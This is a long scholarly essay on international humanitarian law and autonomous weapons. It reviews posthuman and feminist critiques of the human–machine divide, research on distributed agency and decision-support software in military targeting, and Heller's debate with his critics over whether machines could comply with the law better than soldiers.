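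Völkerrechtsblog's *Introducing the Symposium on Feminist Theory and International Law* (2023) outlines Pedro Martínez Esponda's contribution to a symposium on Jones's book. He regards the exclusion of some people from full humanity as a form of systemic corruption, but he finds putting humans before other things an at least plausible philosophical and political choice. A lawyer who agrees with him can object to the treatment of the men in Uruzgan and still reserve the law's first concern for human beings.

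### Protecting war-machines

Arvidsson and Sjöstedt go further and want an IHL that gives humankind no specific priority. Their central term, "war-machine", comes from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. A war-machine is a grouping of many elements that organises its own force and moves regardless of state borders. War is one of its possible consequences but not its goal. A wolf pack, a cyclone, a band of guerrillas or a virus can be a war-machine. A state army is a war-machine that a state has captured for its own purposes.

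Arvidsson and Sjöstedt use the drone swarm as their test case. Programmers model such swarms on insects like the mosquito. The drones share information and divide up tasks without a central command, and if one is shot down, the rest rearrange themselves and carry on. Lawyers classify the swarm as a weapon, so it must pass the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Arvidsson and Sjöstedt think this classification obscures how similar the swarm is to the soldiers beside it. Military training teaches a recruit to subordinate her intentions to her commander's, until she becomes a unit in a larger body. They suggest that the law might treat the swarm as another kind of warfighter, bound by distinction and proportionality, and that the legal review might apply to every new warfighter, including humans.

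More radically, they want the law to protect environments from war-machines and "war-machines from state violence and appropriation". For wolves, or for dolphins trained to search for mines, this would mean that armies should leave them alone. Read this way, the proposal is closer to disarmament than to giving weapons rights. But it makes little sense for drone swarms, because states and their suppliers build them, so there was never a free swarm for the law to protect.

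A partial precedent comes from Colombia, where in 2019 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created after the country's peace agreement, recognised the environment as a "silent victim" of the armed conflict in response to a petition by an Indigenous group. The decision shows that a court can treat something non-human as more than an object. But a forest damaged in war needs only protection, whereas a swarm that kills would also need to carry duties. It is hard to see how it could, since it cannot be imprisoned like a soldier who shoots prisoners. Arvidsson and Sjöstedt insist on "an ethical and political distribution of human responsibility", but they do not explain who would answer for a swarm that was itself a subject of the law. Without that explanation, their proposal would let commanders blame the swarm.

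Arvidsson and Sjöstedt also make the practical argument that law becomes ineffective once it fails to describe its subjects and objects convincingly. Lawyers would want a stronger reason to replace a category, because inaccurate ones can still work. Company law, for example, works tolerably well by treating a company as a person, though it is not one in any ordinary sense. An inaccurate category needs replacing when it causes identifiable harm, and they show such harm more convincingly for the environment than for drones. Two articles of Additional Protocol I forbid widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, but the conditions are so strict that, by their account, nobody has applied either article to a concrete case.

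Some feminist work on swarms is much less hopeful. *Drones, Swarms, and Becoming-Insect* takes up the same insect metaphors and warns that they will become "technologies of racialisation". On this view, armies that adopt the swarm as a model will use it to sort people by race, even though theorists may admire the swarm for having no master.

### The same premise, used against the weapons

Two years before Jones's article, Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber had shown that someone can reject the human-machine binary and still oppose autonomous weapons. Their chapter, *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), opens with a passage from Barad, who holds people responsible for the world because their practices help to shape it. Beneath it they quote a Pentagon roadmap in which automation is "advancing" from systems that need human control towards systems that decide and react by themselves. Suchman and Weber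 argue that the automation of weapons results from particular practices, not from a natural progression that people can only watch, and that people urgently need to intervene in those practices.

Some posthuman and feminist critics trace the word "autonomy" through the philosophy behind artificial intelligence, especially early cybernetics and later work on behaviour-based robots. Cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s, studies control and feedback in animals and machines. Behaviour-based robots respond to their surroundings through many simple routines instead of following a central plan. This history is useful because "autonomy" has more than one meaning. In moral philosophy, an autonomous person governs herself by reasons that she can examine and revise. In cybernetics, a system regulates itself if it uses feedback to stay on course, as a thermostat does. A missile that corrects its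 flight is autonomous in this second sense. An official who confuses the two meanings may mistake better self-regulation for progress towards judgement.

Suchman and Weber also extend the analysis from the weapon to the whole practice of targeting. They assume that killing in war can be legal only if those who do it can tell combatants from non-combatants, and they observe that large sums are going into automated weapons just as this is becoming harder. Someone who studies the whole practice will ask not only how accurate the weapon's sensors are, but also who decided what a combatant looks like and whether anybody on the ground could have known who was one. Suchman and Weber adopt this wider view because it gives critics of the weapons more to object to.

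Suchman and Weber share with Arvidsson and Sjöstedt the premise that soldiers were never independent of their machines, but they want something very different from the law. The premise is descriptive and does not by itself imply anything about whether a weapon is acceptable. Suchman and Weber add the requirement that people must be accountable for killing, Jones adds anti-militarism, and Arvidsson and Sjöstedt add an ethic that gives humans no priority. A supporter of autonomous weapons could also accept the premise and argue that a little more automation therefore changes nothing in principle, but would need a further argument to show that differences of degree do not matter.

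### Theory as a tool, and the law already in place

Johns finds Jones's argument persuasive but has two objections to what Jones does with it. The first is that Jones's method reproduces an image posthuman theorists attack, that of a sovereign human who bends passive things to her will. On Johns's reading, the scholar applies a theory to the weapons debate and obtains more effective regulation, but she meets no resistance from the theory and is unchanged by using it. Johns concludes that this restores the hierarchy of human over thing, with the scholar at the top.

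Jones hopes that the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and the public conscience, could open arms control to a wider ethical debate. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Making Sense of Posthuman Feminist Theory in International Law* (2023), Anastasia Hammerschmied and Amelie Herzog point out that Fyodor Martens, the Russian lawyer who gave the clause its name, judged whether a state was civilised by whether it observed the laws of humanity. He wrote that in the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78 the Russian army had respected humanity, and that only Ottoman irregulars were capable of murdering women and children. Hammerschmied and Herzog ask how Jones's "humanity" differs from the exclusionary kind she criticises elsewhere in her book.

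Arvidsson's defence of using the theory in legal practice partly answers this. She writes that lawyers must accept the constraints of international law and work creatively within them, because even fixed doctrine leaves some room for interpretation. She also wants researchers to immerse themselves in what they study, which would make it harder for them to remain untouched by it. But she adopts the philosopher Rosi Braidotti's description of the posthuman as a "navigational tool", and Johns objected to treating it as a tool.

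The objection is serious for someone who takes from the theory the view that every relation between people and things should be free of mastery, including a scholar's relation to her concepts. But it has no force against someone who takes only the descriptive claim that people and machines already decide together, because a theory has no interests that its user could violate, and how the claim is used doesn't affect whether it is true.

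Johns also objects that law already helps to produce the dangerous combinations of human and machine said to be flying "under the radar" of the debate. She points to national and international commercial law, the law on the use of force and treaties such as NATO's, which help protect the profits of arms manufacturers like Raytheon. A contract that lets a supplier keep the workings of its targeting software secret, for instance, is also law. Anyone who assumes that law has not yet reached these combinations will draft new rules and leave that contract alone, and will also overlook how international law has already contributed to the killing.

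Jones had already seen the danger in 2018, when she, Kendall and Otomo wrote that international law "enables violence whilst seeking to constrain it". They noted that lawyers had opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq as illegal, although a UN Security Council vote would have made it legal. In her thesis, Jones also ties military technology closely to capitalism and faults the European Parliament for treating robots mainly as a source of profit. So the charge that she excuses the law is too strong. But her practical proposals mostly concern arms control and the ethics of design, so Johns's objection to her priorities stands. Changing how armies buy software might affect more strikes than a new treaty would, and it would not require a consensus in Geneva.

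Johns ends by doubting that scholars have to choose between looking for new rules and unpicking old ones. That is reasonable, although campaigners with limited money and staff would still have to decide where to begin.

### Lines that are useful without being sharp

A more ordinary objection to the whole critique is that the line between human and machine can be useful even if it is blurred, like the line between dusk and night in a law on headlights. A gun turret in automatic mode and a soldier with a rifle are still different, however many cases lie between them.

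In *An Invite to Stay With the Trouble* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2023), Maria Elander notes that Jones prefers a continuum to a binary, and adds that "even a continuum has pointy ends". Elander asks what unbiased feminist programming of a weapon would even look like, and agrees with Jones that one has to draw a line at some point. Jones draws hers at developing military technologies to kill or destroy, which separates purposes rather than humans and machines. Her line is no sharper than the human-machine divide she criticises, because she argues in her 2018 article that the links between civil and military technology make the two impossible to distinguish. If her line is usable despite being blurred, the human-machine divide is usable too.

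A better reply starts from Barad's point that practices draw boundaries. Jones quotes the feminist theorist Donna Haraway to similar effect: "We are responsible for boundaries; we are they." On this view, a blurred line is acceptable, but whoever draws it has to say what it is for and answer for what it leaves out. The line between human and machine works reasonably well for identifying weapons that fire without an operator. It is much less useful for judging a strike in which an officer approved what software proposed, because that strike counts as human whether he studied the evidence for an hour or glanced at it.

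A rule is not harmful merely because it leaves something out. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines did not cover artillery, and few people hold that against it. The critique counts against a ban, rather than just showing that the ban is incomplete, only if the narrow rule makes the wider problem worse, either by using up diplomats' attention or by making everything it permits look respectable. Jiang reports that Jones herself worries that any arms control agreement may legitimise the weapons it leaves alone. The history of mines gives some reason to doubt that this always happens, since many of the same states went on to ban cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty lawyer could accept the critics' point and still draft a ban on the turret that fires by itself, as long as she did not let governments cite it as proof that people control the rest.

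## Distributed agency: studying people and machines as one system

Some researchers accept that nobody can divide a targeting decision neatly between an officer and the software, but they still want people to have real influence over it. They study people, software, data and procedures as one socio-technical system. They call the capacity to decide "distributed agency" because they think it arises from how these parts work together. Engineers made a version of this argument long before it reached the debate on targeting.

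### What people and machines are better at

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on which jobs in air traffic control should go to people and which to machines. The report listed people as better at recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at reacting quickly, repeating routine tasks and doing many things at once. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces the later name for this approach, MABA-MABA, to the initials of "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

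Dekker and Woods (2002) object in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that such lists cannot help people and automation work together. Automating a task changes the rest of a person's work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. The lists assume instead that each side has fixed strengths, so a designer can move a task to the machine and leave the person's other work unchanged. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

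Suppose software that flags suspicious vehicles spares an analyst the dull hours she used to spend watching drone video. She still judges the flagged clips, but she has less to compare them with, because those hours also taught her what an ordinary morning in that street looks like. She also has to notice what the software misses, with no alert to prompt her. Bode adds that handing tasks to machines creates new and often unexpected failures, and points to long-documented problems with human vigilance.

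Some people still defend the lists as a good approximation. For many tasks they are. A computer can add up fuel consumption faster than any clerk, for example, without weakening the clerk's judgement. The objection applies where doing one task taught the person how to do another.

Bode finds the same thinking in current military doctrine. The guiding principle in a 2018 British concept note is to decide what to automate according to what humans and machines each do best. An American army official described the aim as finding "the right mix of robotic elements", so that a formation can do more than its people or its robots could separately. Both treat the machine as a tool that serves the people above it. Bode leaves open whether armed forces outside the West think the same way.

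### From control to agency

Bode starts by replacing the word "control". The debate on human control first focused on the moment someone releases a weapon. She argues that the person's role at that point may be only a token one, and that focusing on it draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing data. Other writers have since extended the idea of control to a system's whole life, from research to retirement. But "control" still suggests that one person acts on a thing and is not influenced by it.

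She defines agency as the capacity to make choices and act, which depends on a person's social setting and ability to reason. By this definition, the officer who approved the strike on the lorry lost some agency to the list that directed his attention, even though he kept all his formal powers.

Bode borrows the term "actant" from actor-network theory, an approach in the social study of science, to describe the machine's part. An actant is anyone or anything that takes part in a process, with or without intentions. A speed bump that slows a driver is one example. Like Barad, Bode locates agency in the relations between people and things. She notes that people typically use common sense and context, while software processes details rather than the whole and cannot output "I don't know". But she warns against treating people and software as separate in nature, because people chose the software's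 design and labelled the examples from which it learned.

Bode then draws a line with human agency at one end and machine agency at the other, and places working practices along it. Because she places practices rather than devices, the same program could appear at two points on the line if one headquarters gave its officers an hour and the original video while another gave them half a minute and a coordinate. Practices can also move over time. Bode sees a risk that they will move towards the machine end because there is more data than staff can read, staff have little time, commanders want to fight at machine speed, and people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. Armed forces also connect many systems to one another, so small losses of human agency may add up. She warns that if nobody regulates these practices, people may come to regard them as appropriate simply because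 they are normal.

She recommends four steps for armed forces. They should acknowledge in their planning documents that a human-machine team is a new entity, not just a person with better equipment. They should map their practices along the spectrum, then decide where a tilt towards the machine is acceptable, which she admits is an ethical choice. Finally, they should turn those decisions into principles, practical guidelines and training.

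Her example of the third step is that giving the machine a larger role may matter less in data processing than in nominating targets. This is hard to reconcile with her warning about neglecting the early stages. In the lorry strike, the program's data processing largely determined which vehicle people would nominate. An army that classed such work as low risk would relax its checks where the software had the most influence.

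Bode concludes that design and use must remain "human-centric", and that people must be able to exercise their agency in practice. This evaluative claim does not follow from her description, since Arvidsson and Sjöstedt take a similar view of the facts but reject any priority for humankind. Bode supports the claim with Renic and Schwarz's argument that systematic killing erodes people's capacity for moral judgement. Someone who rejected that argument could accept her whole account of distributed agency and still allow agency to shift from people to machines.

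### Whether a spectrum restores the binary

If human and machine contributions are inseparable, it seems odd to place practices on a spectrum from human to machine. To put a practice two-thirds of the way along, an analyst would have to work out how much each contributed, which Bode says nobody can do.

Invented figures help show what an analyst can and cannot measure. Suppose a headquarters counts how many of every hundred approvals are mistaken under each of four arrangements.

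| | Old software | New software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers with an hour to check | 4 | 2 |
| Officers with a minute to check | 6 | 12 |

The new software halves the mistakes of officers who have an hour to check its output and doubles the mistakes of those who do not, perhaps because the output looks more convincing. There is no correct answer to how many of the hurried officers' twelve mistakes belong to the software, because the same program reduces mistakes when officers have the hour. The headquarters still knows that more time would cut the mistakes from twelve to two, so it is possible to know what a change would achieve without being able to separate the contributions of person and machine.

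Bode usually describes the spectrum by how much room a practice leaves for human agency, and this reading holds despite the objection. An inspector can assess that room, as well as the time and information that van Diggelen and colleagues demand, without assigning anyone a share of agency. But such a scale doesn't need a machine end, because it measures only how much room people have.

Giving the spectrum a machine end also implies that the machine gains whatever agency people lose. Bode's own account gives a reason to doubt this. She notes that decision-support software lets people search more data than they could ever read, which may widen the range of decisions they can make. Conversely, an exhausted staff with an unreliable program may have little capacity to act while the program contributes almost nothing. Two scales, one for what people can do and another for how much the software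 affects the outcome, could represent both cases. The spectrum therefore does bring back part of the binary. This does little harm if an army uses the spectrum to compare two ways of working, but a ministry would mislead people by announcing that its targeting was 70 per cent human.

### The rational officer and his tools

In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Geneva Academy researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that IHL, as its experts commonly understand it, assumes a rational decision-maker who is free of emotion and bias and stays aware enough of what the technology produces to remain in control of it.

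The ideal of legal judgement as neutral reasoning towards the best outcome weakens the case for keeping a human in charge, because it gives a company that sells neutral reasoning a strong argument for replacing the officer. Greipl observes that influential AI scientists and business leaders promise to overcome human bias, and that they answer doubts about the technology with more technology. Her example is a Pentagon research programme on machine-learning systems that explain their rationale.

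Greipl's account of the law is somewhat overstated. Article 57 requires what is feasible, and lawyers judge commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, so a frightened and mistaken commander may still have complied. Some defenders of human control also don't admire the rational ideal. Shany and Shereshevsky, for example, value a soldier's freedom to spare an enemy on a whim. Greipl's criticism works best against people who want a human in charge because they think humans apply the rules more objectively.

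She proposes a "co-constitutive" approach, in which software and its users shape each other. People decide which systems to fund, and developers build assumptions into them. The systems then influence what their users notice and trust, as a map application influences a driver's route. On this view, neither side is neutral, and the influence continues from the first investment to the review after use.

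Greipl's main example is software that looks for threats by analysing how people walk or behave. A civilian with a disability may walk differently or use an assistive device, and if the training data did not represent people like him, the software may flag him. An officer then formally decides whether to classify him as a fighter, but an officer who also finds his movements suspicious is unlikely to notice the mistake.

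A second check is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the software wrongly flags ten of every hundred civilians who limp, and an officer judging alone would also wrongly suspect ten. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong about the same person roughly once in every hundred cases. If the same way of walking causes both errors, they may both be wrong about the same ten people, and the officer will mistake each agreement for independent confirmation.

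Greipl presents this as a risk, not a recorded strike, and a conventional lawyer could treat the problem as a faulty tool. The presumption of civilian status already applies, and an army could test how the software classifies people with disabilities before using it. Greipl expects extra review time to help, but not enough, because the officer may share the assumption that misled the software. Someone has to look for that assumption earlier, in the data and in the officer's training.

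She also fears that a concern for speed and optimisation may replace legal reasoning without anyone noticing. This is harder to test, since the people affected would be unaware of it. A researcher could at least compare the assessments that military lawyers wrote before and after their headquarters adopted such software.

Greipl thinks decision-support systems could protect civilians, especially in decisions above the tactical level, and doesn't want armies to give them up. She also mentions research on software that helps people manage their emotions. But her own argument applies to that software too, because a program that warns an officer he is too angry to decide uses a threshold its designers have already set.

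### Software that keeps changing

Klaudia Klonowska's doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), provides evidence from people who work with these systems. It combines a conventional analysis of the targeting rules with field observations and sixteen interviews, conducted between January 2022 and August 2024. Most of the interviewees were American or Dutch military practitioners, and some worked for NATO. Eight are anonymous, and the others include the commander of Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that experiments with drones and AI. Klonowska's theoretical framework is partly posthuman, and the subtitle of a Völkerrechtsblog podcast episode about her research, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems* (2025), uses Barad's word "intra-actions".

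Klonowska found that armed forces adopt AI slowly and with difficulty, despite promises of faster and better decisions. Training data seldom match battlefield conditions, so engineers keep modifying and retraining the models, sometimes at the front. She calls this "techno-legal tinkering" because she thinks it changes legal norms along with the software. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026), an interview about the thesis, she says armies usually cannot test updated systems adequately and that small code changes can have large consequences.

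Tinkering creates a practical problem for the officer. He may have learned over several months that the software confuses lorries with buses in the rain. After an update it may handle rain well but fail at dusk instead, so he would distrust it in the wrong conditions. A MABA-MABA list would also go out of date, since the machine's strengths would change faster than anyone could write them down.

Klonowska's findings on confidence scores show in more detail how a decision becomes distributed. A confidence score indicates how likely an output is to be correct, so a low score could serve as the "I don't know" that Bode finds missing. Klonowska reports that armed forces struggle to interpret the scores and that users often find them frustrating, a reaction she sums up in the heading "Just Tell Me if it's Right". Some forces therefore experiment with setting a threshold in advance, so that users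 reject the system less often.

Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent and the software displays only what exceeds it. Whoever chose that number decided how much doubt is tolerable, perhaps months before the attack and without knowing where it would take place. The officer sees only the labels that passed and may never learn what the software left out. A score of 90 per cent also does not mean that a particular man is 90 per cent likely to be a fighter. Its reliability depends on how the software performs in that setting, and it may be worthless in a town that looks unlike the training data. Klonowska therefore warns against translating such scores directly into doubt in the legal sense.

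Klonowska found something similar in the dashboards of Task Force 59. Their promoters promise a "single pane of glass", a screen that combines all the data into one clear picture. The screen relies on systems from many private companies, and it is very hard to inspect how they work together. The dashboard also affects what its users consider worth their attention. Klonowska also examined attempts to program the legal standard of the reasonable commander. She concluded that these attempts build developers' subjective choices into the software and shift authority towards the people who design it.

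In her legal analysis, however, the effect on compliance depends on the setting. Statistical errors can lead an attacker to hit the wrong target, but software that analyses an attack's indirect consequences can broaden an assessment of proportionality.

Sixteen interviews in two allied countries are enough to show that officers struggle with confidence scores and that engineers alter software while it is in use. They are weaker evidence of how other armies work, and the last took place in August 2024, before officers could have used today's models. Klonowska's boldest claim, that tinkering shifts the limits of what commanders consider reasonable, needs different evidence, such as a case in which military lawyers approved an attack they would have rejected before the software arrived.

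Like Bode and Greipl, Klonowska keeps a person at the centre of her practical proposal. She argues that commanders should actively question whether relying on a system is reasonable in the situation, and that managing its uncertainties is now part of their responsibilities. This fits easily within Article 57's duty to verify targets. But commanders would find it very hard, because on Klonowska's own evidence they cannot check every output and may not know what the engineers have recently changed. She notes that IHL applies to states and not directly to the companies whose design choices affect whether a commander can comply. An army could partly make up for this by requiring suppliers to report every update and its known failures, and by refusing to buy from those that would not.

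### Software that directs people

Bode, Greipl and Klonowska mostly discuss people who receive advice from software, whereas Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect software to give people orders. They take "centaur" from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who used it for teams in which a human head directs a powerful mechanical body. Sparrow and Henschke think many future teams will instead resemble a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body.

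They start from a difference between software and robotics. Software has become good at work that people find hard, such as combining large amounts of data, while robots still struggle with things people do without thinking, such as climbing over rubble or handling awkward objects. So it is often easier to replace the person who gives directions than the person who carries them out. Amazon's warehouses already use algorithms to tell workers what to fetch and where to find it. In an artillery unit organised this way, people would still tow and load the guns while software chose the targets.

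Sparrow and Henschke expect the same in the infantry. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and has asked industry for an AI "battlefield assistant" to go with it. The assistant would at first only advise. But if it combined information from many sensors and was usually right, a soldier who ignored it would endanger himself and his comrades. Sparrow and Henschke predict its advice would eventually have the force of orders. Like Jones's soldier in an exoskeleton, a soldier with such an assistant would fall outside a ban on autonomous weapons.

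The argument concludes too quickly that advice people rarely reject amounts to command. A driver who follows every instruction from a navigation system still chose the destination. Someone in command can also set goals and punish disobedience, and in a warehouse the company does both through its software. Warehouse workers are arguably under the command of managers they never meet. A soldier with a headset might likewise be taking orders from a general whose priorities engineers wrote into the headset's software.

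Sparrow and Henschke see strong moral reasons for minotaurs. Machines that allocate targets quickly could prevent soldiers from firing on their own side and keep them out of unnecessary danger, and an army fighting for a just cause has good reason to want to win. They weigh these reasons against Kant's principle that nobody should treat people merely as tools, and the republican idea that a free person is not subject to arbitrary power. They concede that both objections also apply to human officers, who send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes. They are left with the intuition that giving machines this authority ranks them above people, which they think supporters of a prohibition would need to clarify and strengthen.

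The minotaur reverses the hierarchy that Bode found in military doctrine, but it keeps the division between a head that decides and a body that obeys. Sparrow and Henschke admit that the contrast with the centaur is "overdrawn", and that the same arrangement can look like either creature depending on where an observer draws the boundary of the team. A squad that follows an AI is a minotaur, but its company is a centaur if a human officer sets the AI's objectives. Bode's spectrum has the same difficulty, since the squad and the company would appear near opposite ends of it. An army that reported only on the company could truthfully say that people were in charge, even though the soldiers in the squad were deciding very little.

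## The case for comparing machines with human soldiers

Bode, Greipl and Klonowska study officers and software together because they think nobody can understand either alone. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, treats soldiers and machines as separate and asks which would break the law less often, but he gives the human no special status. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers often fail at all of this in combat, so he expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with IHL better than people do.

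### The standard, and the objections it leaves out

Heller would allow a state to use an AWS in a given combat situation only if the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as human soldiers would. He notes that most critics who argue from consequences already accept this standard. Christof Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, wrote that states might have a duty to use weapons that complied better than people. Heller agrees. He thinks Article 57, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians, would oblige a state to use an AWS if doing so would reduce civilian casualties.

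Some objections to AWS would hold however well the weapons performed. Heller answers most of them by pointing to older weapons that few people object to. The ICRC complains that someone who launches an AWS does not know which target it will hit, where or when, and so does not apply an intention to each attack. But navies have used the Mark 46 torpedo since the early 1960s, and once a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact, it seeks any submarine within range. Soldiers also fire into places where they only suspect an enemy, to make him move or shoot back. Other critics say that a person who kills should risk his own life or feel the weight of what he has done. Drone pilots do not risk their lives, and one compared killing people to "squashing an ant". Critics also object on grounds of dignity, but a bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows no more about the people below than the commander who activates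 an AWS.

This is an argument from consistency, and a critic can become consistent by objecting to more weapons instead of fewer. Brehm's objection to killing by profile, for example, already covers signature strikes. Heller grants that he cannot rebut someone who thinks machine killing is wrong whatever its results. He can only ask how many additional civilian deaths that person would accept for the principle. Good test results would not refute Shany and Shereshevsky either, because their argument rests on a soldier's freedom not to shoot. The disagreement is about values, so data can show how many more civilians would die if the principle were followed but cannot settle whether the principle justifies those deaths.

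### How much of the law depends on what an attacker can see

Many critics think machines will never comply with the rule of distinction because they cannot read people's intentions. Heller replies that the law seldom requires this and that much of distinction is object recognition. An enemy soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he is asleep. A soldier who has privately decided to surrender remains a target until he "clearly expresses" that intention, usually by putting down his weapon and raising his hands or by waving a white flag. After that, the other side may not shoot him merely because it suspects a trick. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but under the ICRC's guidance this depends on the purpose of the act, such as carrying ammunition to the front, and not on the person's state of mind.

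Heller tests this on a case from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns are visibly toys, the soldier or machine only has to recognise them. If they look real but the mother shouts that they are toys, a machine that translates her language might do better than a foreign soldier. If she shouts nothing that clear, Heller concedes that a human would be better at seeing that the children are playing. But he then imagines a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and has just seen a friend die, and makes the boys fifteen. This soldier could still recognise that the boys are playing, but he may well shoot before he does.

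Heller concedes more on proportionality. He accepts that machines would struggle to estimate an attack's military advantage and to decide whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. But he sees no reason to think that soldiers do this better, and he points out that the problem hardly arises when a weapon shoots down missiles or hunts submarines far from civilians. A more precise weapon would also create fewer hard cases.

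The claim about visible facts is well founded in the law, but it covers less than Heller suggests. Additional Protocol I also protects someone whom an attacker *should* recognise, in the circumstances, as out of the fight. A badly wounded man who cannot lift his arms gives none of the standard signals. Trials could establish how often soldiers and machines miss such people, if they included smoke, rubble and casualties as well as men with their hands up. Trials could not score proportionality assessments in the same way, because the law does not supply correct answers to score them against. Testers could compare a machine's assessments with those of experienced commanders, but this would measure agreement with people whose judgement Heller distrusts.

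### What the studies of soldiers found

The longest part of Heller's case is psychological research, some of which concerns expectations. Joshua Correll and his colleagues showed people brief images of Black and white men holding either guns or everyday objects, and asked them whether to shoot. The participants mistakenly shot Black men more often than white men. They needed less certainty before shooting a Black man, although they were no worse at telling whether he held a gun. In a similar experiment, American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system made more errors when misleading information about an aircraft came early, because their first impression persisted. Students holding a gun were more likely to think that other people were holding one.

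Fatigue and fear further impair soldiers' judgement and aim. Performance on a task involving decisions and short-term memory fell by 25 per cent for each day without sleep. In a Norwegian study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Forty-nine minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. High anxiety reduced the accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent. When police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot suspects, some armed and some surrendering, anxious officers were wrong in nearly a fifth of cases, almost twice as often as calm ones.

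Heller also cites an American army study of 2,000 soldiers in simulated combat, in which a quarter hit fewer than six targets out of ten. He doubts that training can solve these problems. Warning people about their biases has little effect, and a study of naval air-defence officers found that experienced officers had the same biases as novices.

These results show that stressed people make many mistakes, but not that a machine would make fewer, because the experiments tested only people. The figures on marksmanship also have less to do with autonomy than Heller implies, because an army whose soldiers aim badly can give them guided weapons and still let them choose the targets.

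The disasters he describes support different conclusions. The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. More reliance on the machine might have saved the passengers. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had come to expect a suicide attack from a car of that make and model at that place. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the habit of noticing whatever supports an existing belief. An autonomous weapon instructed to find that kind of car at that place would have relied on the same assumption.

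To find out whether soldiers or autonomous weapons identify targets more accurately, an army would have to test both in the same scenarios, with the same information, and count the civilians each attacked and the fighters each missed. Some scenarios would have to include a mistake that headquarters made before the attack began.

### Certifying the weapon beforehand

If people judge badly under pressure, a supervisor who must stop an AWS mid-attack will judge badly too. Heller therefore rejects meaningful human control. He adds that operators of automated systems may also trust the system too much or too little, and that they struggle to switch from dull monitoring to an urgent decision. He expects faster weapons and swarms to make supervision impossible anyway.

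Heller prefers "meaningful human certification", a proposal by the engineer M. L. Cummings. People would choose a lawful target or class of target and establish before the battle that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. They could take their time, rest and discuss the decision with colleagues. Heller admits they would still have biases, but expects them to reason more carefully than someone under fire.

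They would also know less about the attack, a trade-off between prior and real-time control that van Diggelen and colleagues described. If a school bus stops beside the lorry after certification, the weapon has to detect the bus and respond correctly. Certification is therefore only as good as the testers' ability to foresee such changes. Armies could measure this by recording how often real missions involved conditions that the tests left out.

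The proposal also changes what Heller is comparing. He insists that an autonomous weapon decides nothing and only carries out rules that people gave it. If so, he is comparing people who decide early and use such a weapon with people who decide late and use a rifle. The comparison is sensible and may favour the people who decide early. But it does not support his remark that, where compliance with IHL is concerned, "humans are the problem, not the solution", because his preferred arrangement also depends on human judgement.

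### Whether the comparison favours machines from the start

The *Harvard National Security Journal* followed Heller's article with a symposium. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) accuse Heller of judging soldiers as if they were faulty equipment. They argue that machines are bound to look good if war is treated as an engineering problem and distinction as mostly object recognition. They deny that critics think soldiers are good or rational. In their view, people made the laws of war for fallible people who understand what killing means, and machines do not understand this. They accept that a weapon does not decide as a person does, but think it matters that the weapon takes over a role that had required judgement.

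Heller, in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), answers that IHL has its own "machine logic". It sorts people into combatants and civilians, or into fighting and surrendering, usually by what others can see. He thinks frightened soldiers can comply only because the rules are this simple, and that they would break the law far more often if it required them to assess emotions and intentions.

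Part of this dispute is conceptual, because "complying with the law" may mean producing the results the law is meant to achieve or acting on the reasons it gives. Heller's argument requires only the results, which matter most to the people on the ground. But counting results does not quite measure compliance, because under Article 57 an officer who fires without checking has broken the law even if he happens to hit a tank, while one who checks carefully may kill civilians without breaking it. A comparison of civilian deaths would be valuable, but Heller should not treat it as a comparison of lawfulness.

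Schwarz and Renic also object, on more practical grounds, that Heller compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. They call the belief that machines will one day behave better than soldiers "an article of faith". Heller's evidence that machines can recognise uniforms is software from the Chinese company Malong Technologies that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy. His evidence that they can recognise weapons is PatScan, which identified certain types with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Schwarz and Renic traced the PatScan figure to a promotional video for a product that scans for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. They add that bad weather, changes of viewpoint and a shortage of suitable training data make it hard for software to recognise violent behaviour.

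The objection to these two figures is sound. Software has improved since the companies published them, but a higher score on clean photographs would not answer the objection. Heller agrees that companies with something to sell deserve suspicion, and says the burden of proof lies with the state that wants to use the weapon. He thinks autonomous weapons may soon outperform people in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities this might take decades or never happen. He was much less cautious in 2023, when he wrote that better compliance was "only a matter of time".

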